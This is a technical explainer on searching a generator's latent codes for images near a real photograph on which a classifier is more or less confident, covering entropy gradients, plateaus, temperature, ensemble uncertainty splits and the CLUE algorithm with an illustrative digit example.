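# Optimising Prediction Entropy to Find Low-Confidence and High-Confidence Images Near a Real Image

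## What prediction entropy measures and how a generator supplies nearby images

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Prediction entropy summarises those probabilities in one number, which is small when a single class has nearly all the probability and large when several classes share it. To find out why a classifier is unsure about a photograph, researchers can use a second model, an image generator, to search for pictures that look much like the photograph but have lower or higher entropy. If the low-entropy pictures all have a sharper outline, for example, the photograph's blurred outline may be what lowered the classifier's confidence. Most published searches are for images with higher confidence, though some are for images with lower confidence.

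### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that a class with logit sᵢ receives the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, fox and dog, and gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

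Prediction entropy is then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For the photograph, the three terms are 0.271, 0.344 and 0.217, so H is about 0.83 nats, the nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. The maximum for three classes is 1.10 nats, so 0.83 is fairly high, but it would be low for a thousand classes, where the maximum is 6.91 nats.

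The top probability, here 0.665, is the most common measure of confidence and is simpler than entropy. Another measure is the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, here 0.42. All three measures rank images identically when there are only two classes, but they can disagree when there are more, as three sets of probabilities with the same top value show.

| Probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
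|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665, 0.335, 0 | 0.665 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 0.665, 0.1675, 0.1675 | 0.665 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The last row is the most confident of the three predictions by margin but the least confident by entropy. This disagreement grows with the number of classes. With a thousand classes, a prediction with a top probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats if one other class has the remaining half, or 4.15 nats if the other 999 classes share it evenly. Searches that optimise different measures may therefore return different images.

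Prediction entropy does not show whether the classifier is right. Calibration relates the two, by measuring how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often it is correct. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). Calibration is a property of the classifier, so measuring it takes many images, whereas entropy can be computed for one. The standard procedure groups predictions by top probability and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Hekler and colleagues found an average gap of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a recent network that was right 86.2% of the time, and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer, which was right 81.8% of the time. Earlier networks were typically overconfident, while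 ConvNeXt and its contemporaries gave probabilities that were too low.

Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number, a correction known as temperature scaling, removes much of this error. It cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016. The correction never changes which class comes first, but it does change the entropy. Doubling the logits in the example above, from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 nats. An image on which two classes tie and the third is practically excluded stays at 0.69 nats, so it is the more confident case before the doubling and the less confident one after. The scale of the logits therefore affects entropy values and can even reverse the ranking of two images.

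### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real overlap between classes in the data. A handwritten digit whose upper strokes almost meet may be a 4 or a 9, and training a classifier on a million more digits would not reveal which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having seen too little relevant data. A digit classifier has no training data relevant to a picture of a boot, but its softmax must still assign the ten digits probabilities that sum to 1.

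Entropy can identify ambiguous images but is unreliable for unfamiliar ones. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested both cases using a training set that mixed ordinary digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, with a new set of deliberately ambiguous ones, which *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) describes as including 4s that look like 9s. The unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones well, but it took arbitrary values on the clothing, and classifiers with the same training data could give the same garment low, high or intermediate entropy. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) report a similar problem with the top probability, which tends to be close to one and is particularly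 unreliable away from the training data. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that an image is familiar to the classifier.

An ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which an ordinary single classifier cannot do. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) sets out the usual calculation. The entropy of the models' averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two models and two classes. If both models output (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.69 nats, and all of it is aleatoric because the image is ambiguous to each model on its own. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total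 is still 0.69 nats. But each model now has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between them and counts as epistemic. A single classifier's entropy can rise for either reason, so a search that lowers it may be reducing either kind of uncertainty.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not separated as cleanly as the textbook labels "irreducible" and "reducible" suggest. Sokol and colleagues note that an extra measurement can sometimes separate overlapping classes, which reduces uncertainty that no number of further examples would reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet remains after any amount of data of the kind the model meets in use, although a single observation of another kind removes it. The rough distinction is still useful for interpreting images, because it separates changes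 that resolve an ambiguous shape from changes that replace something unfamiliar.

### Generators and latent codes

A generator G turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). Once G is trained on a large collection of images, typical codes produce plausible pictures, and a small change in the code usually produces a small, coherent change in the picture, such as a thicker stroke or a slightly turned head. G is therefore a convenient source of images near a real one.

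The literature uses three families of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code and serves as the generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that VAEs tend to produce blurry images, GANs are often unstable to train, and diffusion models have become the standard because they avoid both problems.

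A search around a real photograph x₀ needs that photograph's latent code. If the generator comes with an encoder, one pass through it supplies the code. Otherwise the researcher has to invert the generator by looking for the code z* that makes G(z*) as close as possible to x₀ under some measure of image difference. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the trade-off between speed and fidelity for GANs. A separately trained encoder is fast, adjusting the code step by step for each photograph is slower but more faithful, and hybrid methods start the adjustment from the encoder's output. As *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) explains, codes that reproduce a photograph more exactly tend to respond less well to later editing, so a researcher may accept a slightly worse copy to get a code that responds better.

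The reconstruction is the image that the generator returns for the photograph's code before any search. It is almost never identical to the photograph, and for VAEs and GANs the reason is largely geometric. When a code contains far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, the pictures that the generator can make form a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, and a real photograph nearly always lies slightly off it. Normalising flows, which are networks that are reversible by construction, avoid this problem, but *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) notes that their codes must contain as many numbers as the image.

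In diffusion models the initial noise can serve as the code, and it is as large as the image the model denoises. Errors arise instead in recovering the noise behind a real photograph. The standard procedure runs the denoising steps backwards, but each backward step needs the network's output at a point the procedure has not reached yet, so it substitutes the output at the current point. The resulting small errors accumulate from step to step and spoil the reconstruction, as *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) describes. Newer procedures correct each step and produce nearly perfect copies, according to the comparisons in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026). However, many diffusion models work on a version of the image compressed by a VAE, which adds its own error. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*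 (2026) excludes this error from its measurements.

Reconstruction error can change the classifier's confidence before the search begins. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, passed uncertain MNIST digits through VAEs of different capacity. Reconstruction alone lowered the entropy substantially with the weakest VAEs, presumably because they smoothed away the odd strokes that had made the digits uncertain. Pohland and Tomlin found a similar effect on a competency score, which multiplies the top probability by an estimate of how closely the image resembles the training data. Merely reconstructing low-scoring images raised the score above the threshold for 88.67% of those from a simulated lunar landscape and 74.67% of those showing speed-limit signs. Part of that rise may come from the score itself, because it depends on how well an autoencoder can rebuild the image, and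 an image that an autoencoder has just produced is likely to be easy to rebuild.

The reconstruction is therefore the sensible baseline for a search, with the original photograph's entropy reported beside it. *PRISM* (2025), a study of medical images, compared the classifier's logits for the original and the reconstruction and found that they barely differed.

Nearness in latent code is also an imperfect guide to what people see. Mukhoti and colleagues used ambiguous digits that a VAE decoded from mixtures of two different digits' codes, with labels from an existing classifier. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to judge a sample of these images and of ordinary MNIST digits, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten numerals. The human majority disagreed with the existing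 label for about 33% of the generated digits, compared with about 3% of the ordinary ones. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 in the generator's code may look to a person like a plain 9, or like no digit at all.

### What would make the classifier surer?

A counterfactual image is an image altered so that a classifier's output changes in a chosen way, usually to a different class. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gives the example of a handwritten 3 altered until a digit classifier labels it an 8. Oueslati and colleagues list three requirements: the output must change, the image must stay close to the original, and it must remain plausible. The plausibility requirement excludes adversarial examples, which meet the other two through tiny pixel changes that alter the classifier's output but that a person can't see. Searching through a generator's latent codes is one way to enforce plausibility,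 because the generator can't easily produce that kind of pixel noise.

An entropy-lowering search keeps this framework but replaces the target class with a target level of confidence. Antorán and colleagues developed CLUE, an early and influential search of this type, to find the smallest realistic change that makes the model certain of its decision. The gradient of the entropy shows which way to move the latent code.

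The two questions can have different answers. The earlier photograph had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for cat, fox and dog. An edit that produces 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09 changes the predicted class to fox, which is all that a class-changing search requires, and raises the entropy to 0.93 nats. An edit that produces 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 lowers the entropy to 0.22 nats and leaves the prediction at cat. Probabilities of 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01 give the same entropy with a confident prediction of fox, because entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. Unless the researcher adds a constraint, a search that lowers entropy may strengthen the original prediction or switch to another class, so a report should give the predicted class together with the entropy.

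The word "counterfactual" also has a stronger meaning in research on causation, where it describes what would have happened in the world if one thing had been different. Antorán and colleagues explicitly make no causal assumptions, and their altered images concern only the classifier's output.

The central question about these searches is what a researcher can conclude from the difference between the low-entropy and high-entropy images. Suppose a search starts from a 9 that the classifier is unsure about and returns a similar digit with its loop closed, on which the classifier is nearly certain. The gap in the loop may have caused the low confidence. But the generator may also have thickened the stroke in the same edit, because closed loops and thick strokes went together in its training images, and the classifier may have responded to the thickness. The reconstruction may have closed half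 the gap before the search began. A second search from the same digit might have opened the loop further and produced an image that the classifier labelled a 4 with equal confidence.

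## Mathematical analysis of raising and lowering entropy

A search can close the loop of an uncertain 9 or open it into a 4, depending on how the entropy changes around the starting image. The gradient of the entropy measures that change. It can be derived in a few lines of calculus, and it also shows where a search will stall and when it can change the predicted class.

### The entropy gradient

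Raising one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The response of class i's probability to logit k is

∂pᵢ/∂sₖ = pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ),

where δᵢₖ equals 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. This is a standard result, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives step by step. The chain rule gives the response of H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ as −Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + 1) ∂pᵢ/∂sₖ, and substituting the first formula turns this into

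∂H/∂sₖ = −pₖ(ln pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1).

The last sum equals 1 − H, so the expression simplifies to

∂H/∂sₖ = −pₖ(ln pₖ + H).

A second form is easier to interpret. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, rewrite the entropy as ln Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) − s̄, where s̄ is the average logit weighted by the probabilities. Then ln pₖ + H equals sₖ − s̄, and the gradient is −pₖ(sₖ − s̄). Lowering the entropy therefore means raising the logits above this average and reducing those below it, with each logit's distance from the average weighted by its class's probability.

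The earlier photograph had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, fox and dog, and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Its probability-weighted average logit is 1.58. The gradient of entropy with respect to the logits is −0.665 × 0.42 = −0.28 for cat, +0.14 for fox and +0.14 for dog. The fox and dog values are almost equal because fox has more probability but dog's logit is further below the average. The three values sum to zero because entropy depends only on the gaps between logits.

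A search adjusts the latent code z, so the gradient has to pass back through the classifier and then through the generator:

∇H(z) = J_Gᵀ J_fᵀ ∇H(s).

J_f describes how each logit changes with each pixel, and J_G describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Suppose one number in the code controls how sharp the ears look, and raising it by one unit adds 0.5 to the cat logit, subtracts 0.2 from the fox logit and doesn't change the dog logit. The entropy then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−0.28) + (−0.2) × 0.14, or about −0.17 nats per unit. A search for lower entropy would therefore sharpen the ears, and a search for higher entropy would blur them. An edit that raised all three logits by the same amount would not change the entropy, however large the increase.

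### Where the gradient nearly vanishes

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap g between the logits, so the entropy gradient reduces to a single derivative, dH/dg = −p(1 − p)g, where p is the top probability.

| Gap between logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.692 | −0.025 |
| 1.54 | 0.824 | 0.465 | −0.224 |
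| 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 | −0.033 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | −0.00045 |

The slope is steepest at a top probability of about 0.82 and shrinks towards both ends. Ma and colleagues show that with more classes, the gradient likewise falls to zero as the top probability approaches 1 or as all classes approach equal probability. The softmax causes this at the confident end. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that once the top probability passes about 0.99, an image becomes practically indistinguishable from one ten times as far from the decision boundary.

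Some papers appear to report the opposite. According to *Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation with Maximum Squares Loss* (2019), the entropy gradient grows without limit near certainty. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability p, which is ln((1 − p)/p) for two classes. But a search can change p only through the softmax, whose derivative, p(1 − p), shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

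When the classifier recognises an ordinary photograph with a logit gap of 10, an entropy-lowering search can remove only the remaining 0.0005 nats. An entropy-raising search has almost the whole range available, but it starts with a gradient nearly 500 times smaller than the maximum. Optimisers that rescale their steps can compensate for a small gradient, but not when a penalty on distance from the photograph outweighs it. Antorán and colleagues suspect a similar effect in CLUE, whose loss is the entropy plus a distance. On MNIST, the search starts near the minimum of the distance term, and the entropy gradient may be too weak to move it away. They consider this partly desirable, since the nearest confident image to a confident image is the image itself, and they ran CLUE only on roughly the 20% of test cases with the most uncertainty.

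The other plateau lies near a tie between two classes. With probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.70 nats and the gradient is −0.003, −0.003 and +0.006. Descending this gradient raises both leading logits equally, which pushes the third class's probability towards zero and leaves the tie in place. If one of the two is slightly ahead, its lead grows, but slowly at first. A search that moved the logits directly with a step size of 0.1 would need about a hundred steps to widen a gap of 0.01 to 1. The plateau also delays a search that raises entropy. Three equally likely classes would give 1.10 nats, but the gradient towards the third class is so small that the search may stop at a two-way ambiguity.

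### Which answer a search sharpens

Entropy does not depend on which class has the high probability, so it has a separate minimum for each class. The starting point and the available edits determine which minimum a search approaches.

If a search could set the logits freely, each descent step would change logit k in proportion to pₖ(sₖ − s̄). The leading class has both the largest probability and the logit furthest above the average, so its logit would gain more than any other, and its lead would grow with every step, whatever the step size. The predicted class would therefore never change, and if it were wrong, the search would make the classifier more confident in the error.

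This tendency appears in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a classifier's weights during use, often by minimising the entropy of its predictions on new, unlabelled images. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) applied it to ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial fog. The classifier labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, although only 0.2% showed one. At a new hospital, a classifier of tissue slides labelled 85.0% of samples normal when the true share was 49.6%, and entropy minimisation raised the predicted share to 100%. At another hospital, where the initial bias was milder, entropy minimisation helped by lowering the predicted share from 62.8% to 52.4%, against a true share of 49.8%.

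Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that, in many errors on corrupted images, the true class scored only slightly below the wrongly predicted class. Sharpening the prediction pushes the true class down further in these cases. Both studies change the weights rather than the images, so their percentages do not carry over to image searches, but the gradient with respect to the logits is the same.

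The slide classifier could improve because shared weights link the predictions for different images, which lets individual predictions change class. A generator links logits in a similar way, because it can make only certain edits and each edit changes several logits at once. Suppose the only available edit to the cat photograph narrows the muzzle, and each unit of this edit adds 1 to the fox logit, subtracts 2 from the dog logit and leaves the cat logit unchanged.

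| Amount of edit | Cat | Fox | Dog | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.881 | under 0.001 | 0.37 |

The entropy falls throughout, even as the predicted class changes from cat to fox. This is possible because the falling probability of dog lowers the entropy more than the narrowing gap between the cat and fox probabilities raises it.

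An image that changes gradually can switch class only by passing through a tie between its two most probable classes, where neither can have more than half the probability. The entropy at such a tie is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A search that starts below this value and only lowers entropy in small steps therefore keeps its original class. With exactly two classes, this applies to every starting point except the tie itself. If the class changes anyway, the search must have taken a step large enough to skip the high-entropy region or allowed a temporary rise in entropy.

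Antorán and colleagues set their threshold for an uncertain digit at 0.5 nats, so some of their searches could have started below this barrier. They added random noise to the starting codes and obtained several confident versions of the same digit, often in different classes. They also tested an extra penalty for departing from the original prediction. A stronger penalty changed the class less often but generally removed less uncertainty. With a moderate penalty on MNIST, the classifier's predictions were correct more often for the altered digits than for the originals. A change of class can therefore be a correction, but entropy alone is not enough to identify which changes are corrections.

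### Entropy compared with other objectives

A search can also optimise other measures of confidence, such as top probability and margin, both defined earlier, or the margin between the two highest logits. Another option is cross-entropy, −Σᵢ tᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how far the prediction is from a target distribution t that the researcher chooses. Its gradient is pₖ − tₖ.

The table shows each objective's push on the logits. The second column is for the cat photograph. The last two columns show the largest push on any logit, first for a confident prediction (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) and then for the near tie (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001).

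| Objective | Push on cat, fox, dog | Confident prediction | Near tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the entropy | +0.28, −0.14, −0.14 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Raise the top probability | +0.22, −0.16, −0.06 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Raise the probability margin | +0.39, −0.35, −0.04 | 0.0015 | 0.50 |
| Raise the logit margin | +1, −1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy to "certainly cat" | +0.33, −0.24, −0.09 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
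| Cross-entropy to equal shares | −0.33, +0.09, +0.24 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Of the objectives that increase confidence, only entropy pushes fox and dog down about equally. The others mainly push down the runner-up, fox, so they are more likely to find the features that separate cat from fox. Entropy is also the only one that stalls at a tie. The logit margin never stalls, so it keeps rewarding changes long after the probabilities have stopped moving.

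The difference is greatest when a search starts from a photograph the classifier is confident about and tries to make the classifier unsure. In that case, cross-entropy to equal shares pushes almost 90 times as hard as entropy. *Get Confused Cautiously* (2024) reports a similar contrast in making language models forget memorised text, where maximising entropy gave much smaller gradients than a related loss with a smoothed target. The paper describes the small gradients as an advantage because they keep updates stable, but they hinder an image search on a plateau. However, with a thousand classes, the equal-shares target is probably out of reach for any image near the photograph. A target of half cat and half fox is more realistic, but the researcher must then choose in advance which ambiguity to look for.

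With many classes, small probabilities can together contribute a lot of entropy, so lowering entropy does not always raise confidence. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy is about 1.02 nats, with 0.09 from the top class and 0.92 from the other 999. A tie between two classes, each with a probability of 0.5, has an entropy of only 0.69 nats. An entropy-lowering search could in principle move from the first state to the second and count as a success, even though the top probability fell from 0.9 to 0.5. States with equal entropy can differ just as much, since a top probability of about 0.935 with the rest spread evenly also gives 0.69 nats. Reporting the two highest probabilities with the entropy makes such cases visible.

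### The effect of temperature

When temperature scaling divides the logits by T, the ranking of the classes stays the same but the entropy changes at the rate

dH/dT = Var(s)/T³,

where Var(s) is the variance of the logits weighted by the scaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher temperature always raises the entropy, unless all the logits are equal. For the cat photograph, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises it from 0.83 to 1.02 nats, and cat still comes first.

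Temperature also moves the plateaus. For a two-class photograph with a logit gap of 10, the slope of the entropy is −0.00045 at T = 1. At T = 5 the gap in the softmax is only 2, and the slope with respect to the original gap is −0.042, about 90 times steeper. Ma and colleagues put a temperature into one part of their entropy objective for a related reason, and found that the best setting was higher for models with higher average confidence. But temperature can also change which of two images has the lower entropy, so a study should report the temperature it used, since two searches with the same generator and photograph may disagree because of this setting alone.

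### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

One formula expresses the earlier split of an ensemble's entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For M models, write pₘ for the probabilities from model m and p̄ for their average. The total entropy is then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄).

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the expected entropy. The second, the epistemic part, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each model's probabilities are from the average. This second term equals the mutual information between the class and the choice of model. If one model gives (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.5, 0.5), the average is (0.7, 0.3) and the total entropy is 0.61 nats, of which 0.51 is expected entropy and 0.10 is mutual information.

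A single network cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty because it supplies only one set of probabilities. With M = 1, the average equals the model's output, the divergence is zero, and the formula counts all the entropy as aleatoric, even when a digit classifier is given an image of a boot. As Sokol and colleagues explain, epistemic uncertainty requires a distribution over possible probability distributions, and the members of an ensemble are a sample from it. Antorán and colleagues used 300 stored sets of weights for their MNIST classifier. When they applied CLUE to ordinary single networks, they could explain only the uncertainty due to noise in the data.

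Researchers disagree about whether the standard split measures what it should. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023), Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues object that the split treats the averaged prediction as if it came from the true model that generated the data. Their later paper, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), starts from the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. The true model is unknown, so any usable measure must approximate it. Combining three choices of predicting model with three ways to approximate the true model gives nine measures, including the standard one.

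Schweighofer and colleagues compared these measures using ensembles of ten networks on small colour images. The best measure depended on whether a single network or the average made the prediction, but the practical differences were modest. In one test, a single network answered only the cases on which it was most certain, and its accuracy was summarised in one score across different shares of answered cases. The network's own entropy scored 87.5, compared with 88.2 for the best measure and 79.7 for the baseline, so the entropy of one network ranked familiar images by reliability nearly as well as the best measure.

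The results on unfamiliar images are a greater problem for interpreting searches. In theory, epistemic measures should be the best at detecting such images, but an epistemic measure ranked first in only one of 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. They did better on moderately corrupted versions of familiar images. The measures also agreed closely on familiar data but only weakly on unfamiliar data. A search that lowers the mutual information makes the models agree, but this does not by itself show that the new image resembles their training data.

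### High confidence far from the data

Agreement and low entropy can both occur far from any real image. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for low entropy in a large class of networks. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and many image classifiers are built from ReLUs and linear operations. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

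The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the gap between any two logits is α times a fixed number, plus a constant. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and every other logit therefore grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to 1 and the entropy tends to 0. The result holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in the region. Temperature scaling only delays this outcome, because a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant.

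Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains. They multiplied random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for an MNIST classifier and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% for at least 98.7% of the noise images on all four datasets. They also optimised valid noise images for top probability, a score related to entropy. This raised the average top probability of the CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.825 to 1.000, and the images still looked like noise.

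An entropy-lowering search over unrestricted pixels can therefore succeed without finding any feature of real objects, as later experiments on pixel changes confirm. Changes to the classifier reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure on noise, including the nearby noise that produced the highest confidence they could find. Average confidence on optimised noise fell to 0.112 for CIFAR-10, close to the 0.1 of an even spread across its ten classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that increasingly dominates the original ones as an input moves away from the data.

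A generator reduces the problem by limiting which images the search can reach, but does not remove it. If the generator is also a ReLU network and its output is unbounded, the generator and classifier together form one large ReLU network whose input is the latent code. The same argument then applies to the code, so a search can lower the entropy by making the code's numbers ever larger. If a final function keeps the pixels within range, larger numbers are no longer guaranteed to lower the entropy. In the area that Antorán and colleagues mapped of a two-dimensional code for MNIST, the outer regions and the gaps between clusters of digits instead produced images with high entropy. Because entropy is so hard to predict far from typical codes, a search needs a distance penalty or a limit on the size of the code, even with a generator.

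## How the search around one real image is run

The best-known search for a more confident version of a real image is CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations). Most later methods change one part of it, such as the starting point, the limit on distance, the objective or the optimiser. Reversing one sign turns CLUE into a search for a less confident image, but that search behaves quite differently.

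### The CLUE algorithm

CLUE takes the photograph x₀ and passes it through a VAE's encoder, which supplies the starting code z₀. It then repeats four steps:

1. Decode the current code z into an image G(z).
2. Compute the classifier's entropy on that image.
3. Add a penalty for the distance between the image and x₀.
4. Adjust the code to lower the total.

When the total stops falling, the decoder turns the final code into the altered image. Antorán and colleagues define the total, or loss, as

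L(z) = H(G(z)) + λₓ‖G(z) − x₀‖₁ + λ_y·CE(G(z), x₀).

The second term adds up the absolute pixel differences, so the search tends to leave most pixels unchanged. Antorán and colleagues chose λₓ for each dataset so that entropy and distance had similar magnitudes. For MNIST it was 25 divided by the 784 pixels, or about 0.032. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning ten black pixels white adds about 0.32 nats to the objective, so the change improves the objective only if it reduces entropy by more than that.

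The third term is an optional penalty on changed predictions, defined as the cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions for the altered image and for the original. The main experiments set the penalty's weight, λ_y, to zero, so the search can change the predicted class without penalty. On MNIST, a moderate penalty with λ_y at about 0.7 made predictions more accurate.

The search uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each step using recent gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1, each number in the code moves by roughly 0.1 per iteration. CLUE runs for at least three iterations and at most 35, so a number can move by about 3.5 in total, which is large for a VAE whose typical codes have values near 1. The search stops early if the loss falls by less than 1% of its starting value in three consecutive iterations. The MNIST classifier averages the predictions of 300 sets of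 weights, so a full run on one digit requires about 10,500 classifier evaluations.

The starting code matters most for complex images. On MNIST, searches from the encoder's code and from a code of all zeros removed similar amounts of uncertainty, but the encoder's code led to smaller changes. Antorán and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.15 for searches with random noise in the starting code. In a few cases the entropy barely fell, which they attribute to an unlucky start.

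To display the result, CLUE subtracts the original image from the altered one and multiplies each pixel's difference by its own absolute value. Positive values show where adding ink would raise confidence, and negative values show where removing it would. The multiplication turns a difference of 0.1 into 0.01 and one of 0.8 into 0.64. This makes small changes fainter relative to large ones, which hides faint reconstruction noise but also faint genuine changes.

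Large reconstruction errors remain visible, so with small VAEs some of the highlighted regions were places where the VAE had failed to copy the digit. Subtracting the reconstruction instead of the original image would leave only the changes that the search made.

### Searching for lower confidence

An entropy-raising search reverses the sign of the entropy term and keeps the distance penalty:

L(z) = −H(G(z)) + λₓ‖G(z) − x₀‖₁.

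Reversing the sign of the whole loss would be a mistake, because it would reward the search for moving away from the photograph.

When the classifier is already confident about the photograph, a search that lowers entropy can reduce it very little. A search that raises entropy starts on the plateau described earlier, with the distance penalty at full strength from the first step.

Suppose a photograph has a gap of 10 between its two leading logits. Moving one number in the code by one unit narrows the gap by 1 and adds 0.03 nats to the distance term. Reaching a tie would add 0.30 nats of distance and 0.69 nats of entropy, so it would lower the loss overall. But the entropy initially rises by only 0.00045 nats per unit, less than a sixtieth of the rise in distance. Entropy does not start rising faster than distance until the gap has narrowed to about 5.1, and by then the loss has risen by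 0.11 nats. Gradient descent only moves in directions that immediately lower the loss, so it leaves the photograph unchanged.

CLUE's early stopping rule makes this worse. It ends the search after three small improvements in a row, and on a plateau every improvement is small. The threshold of 1% of the starting loss also works only if that loss is positive, but the reversed loss can be zero or negative. An entropy-raising search therefore needs a different stopping rule, such as a fixed number of iterations or a target entropy.

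To get off the plateau, the search can start from a code some distance from the photograph's own, use a higher softmax temperature, or aim for an even split between two named classes. It can also replace the distance penalty with a fixed limit, within which movement is not penalised.

The two searches also tend to end in different parts of the latent space, because low entropy is common inside the clusters of digits and high entropy is common in the gaps between them. Codes in the gaps decode to poor-quality digits, so a search that raises entropy may return an ambiguous digit or just a badly drawn one.

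### An illustrative run on a digit between 4 and 9

The following run uses invented numbers to show how the quantities are related. The photograph shows a 9 with a gap at the top of its loop, which makes it look partly like a 4. The classifier gives most of the probability to 9 and 4, a little to 7, and none to the other digits. Distance is the sum of absolute pixel differences from the original, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

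| Image | Probabilities of 4, 9, 7 | Label | Entropy (nats) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.30, 0.66, 0.04 | 9 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Low-entropy result | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 9 | 0.11 | 24 |
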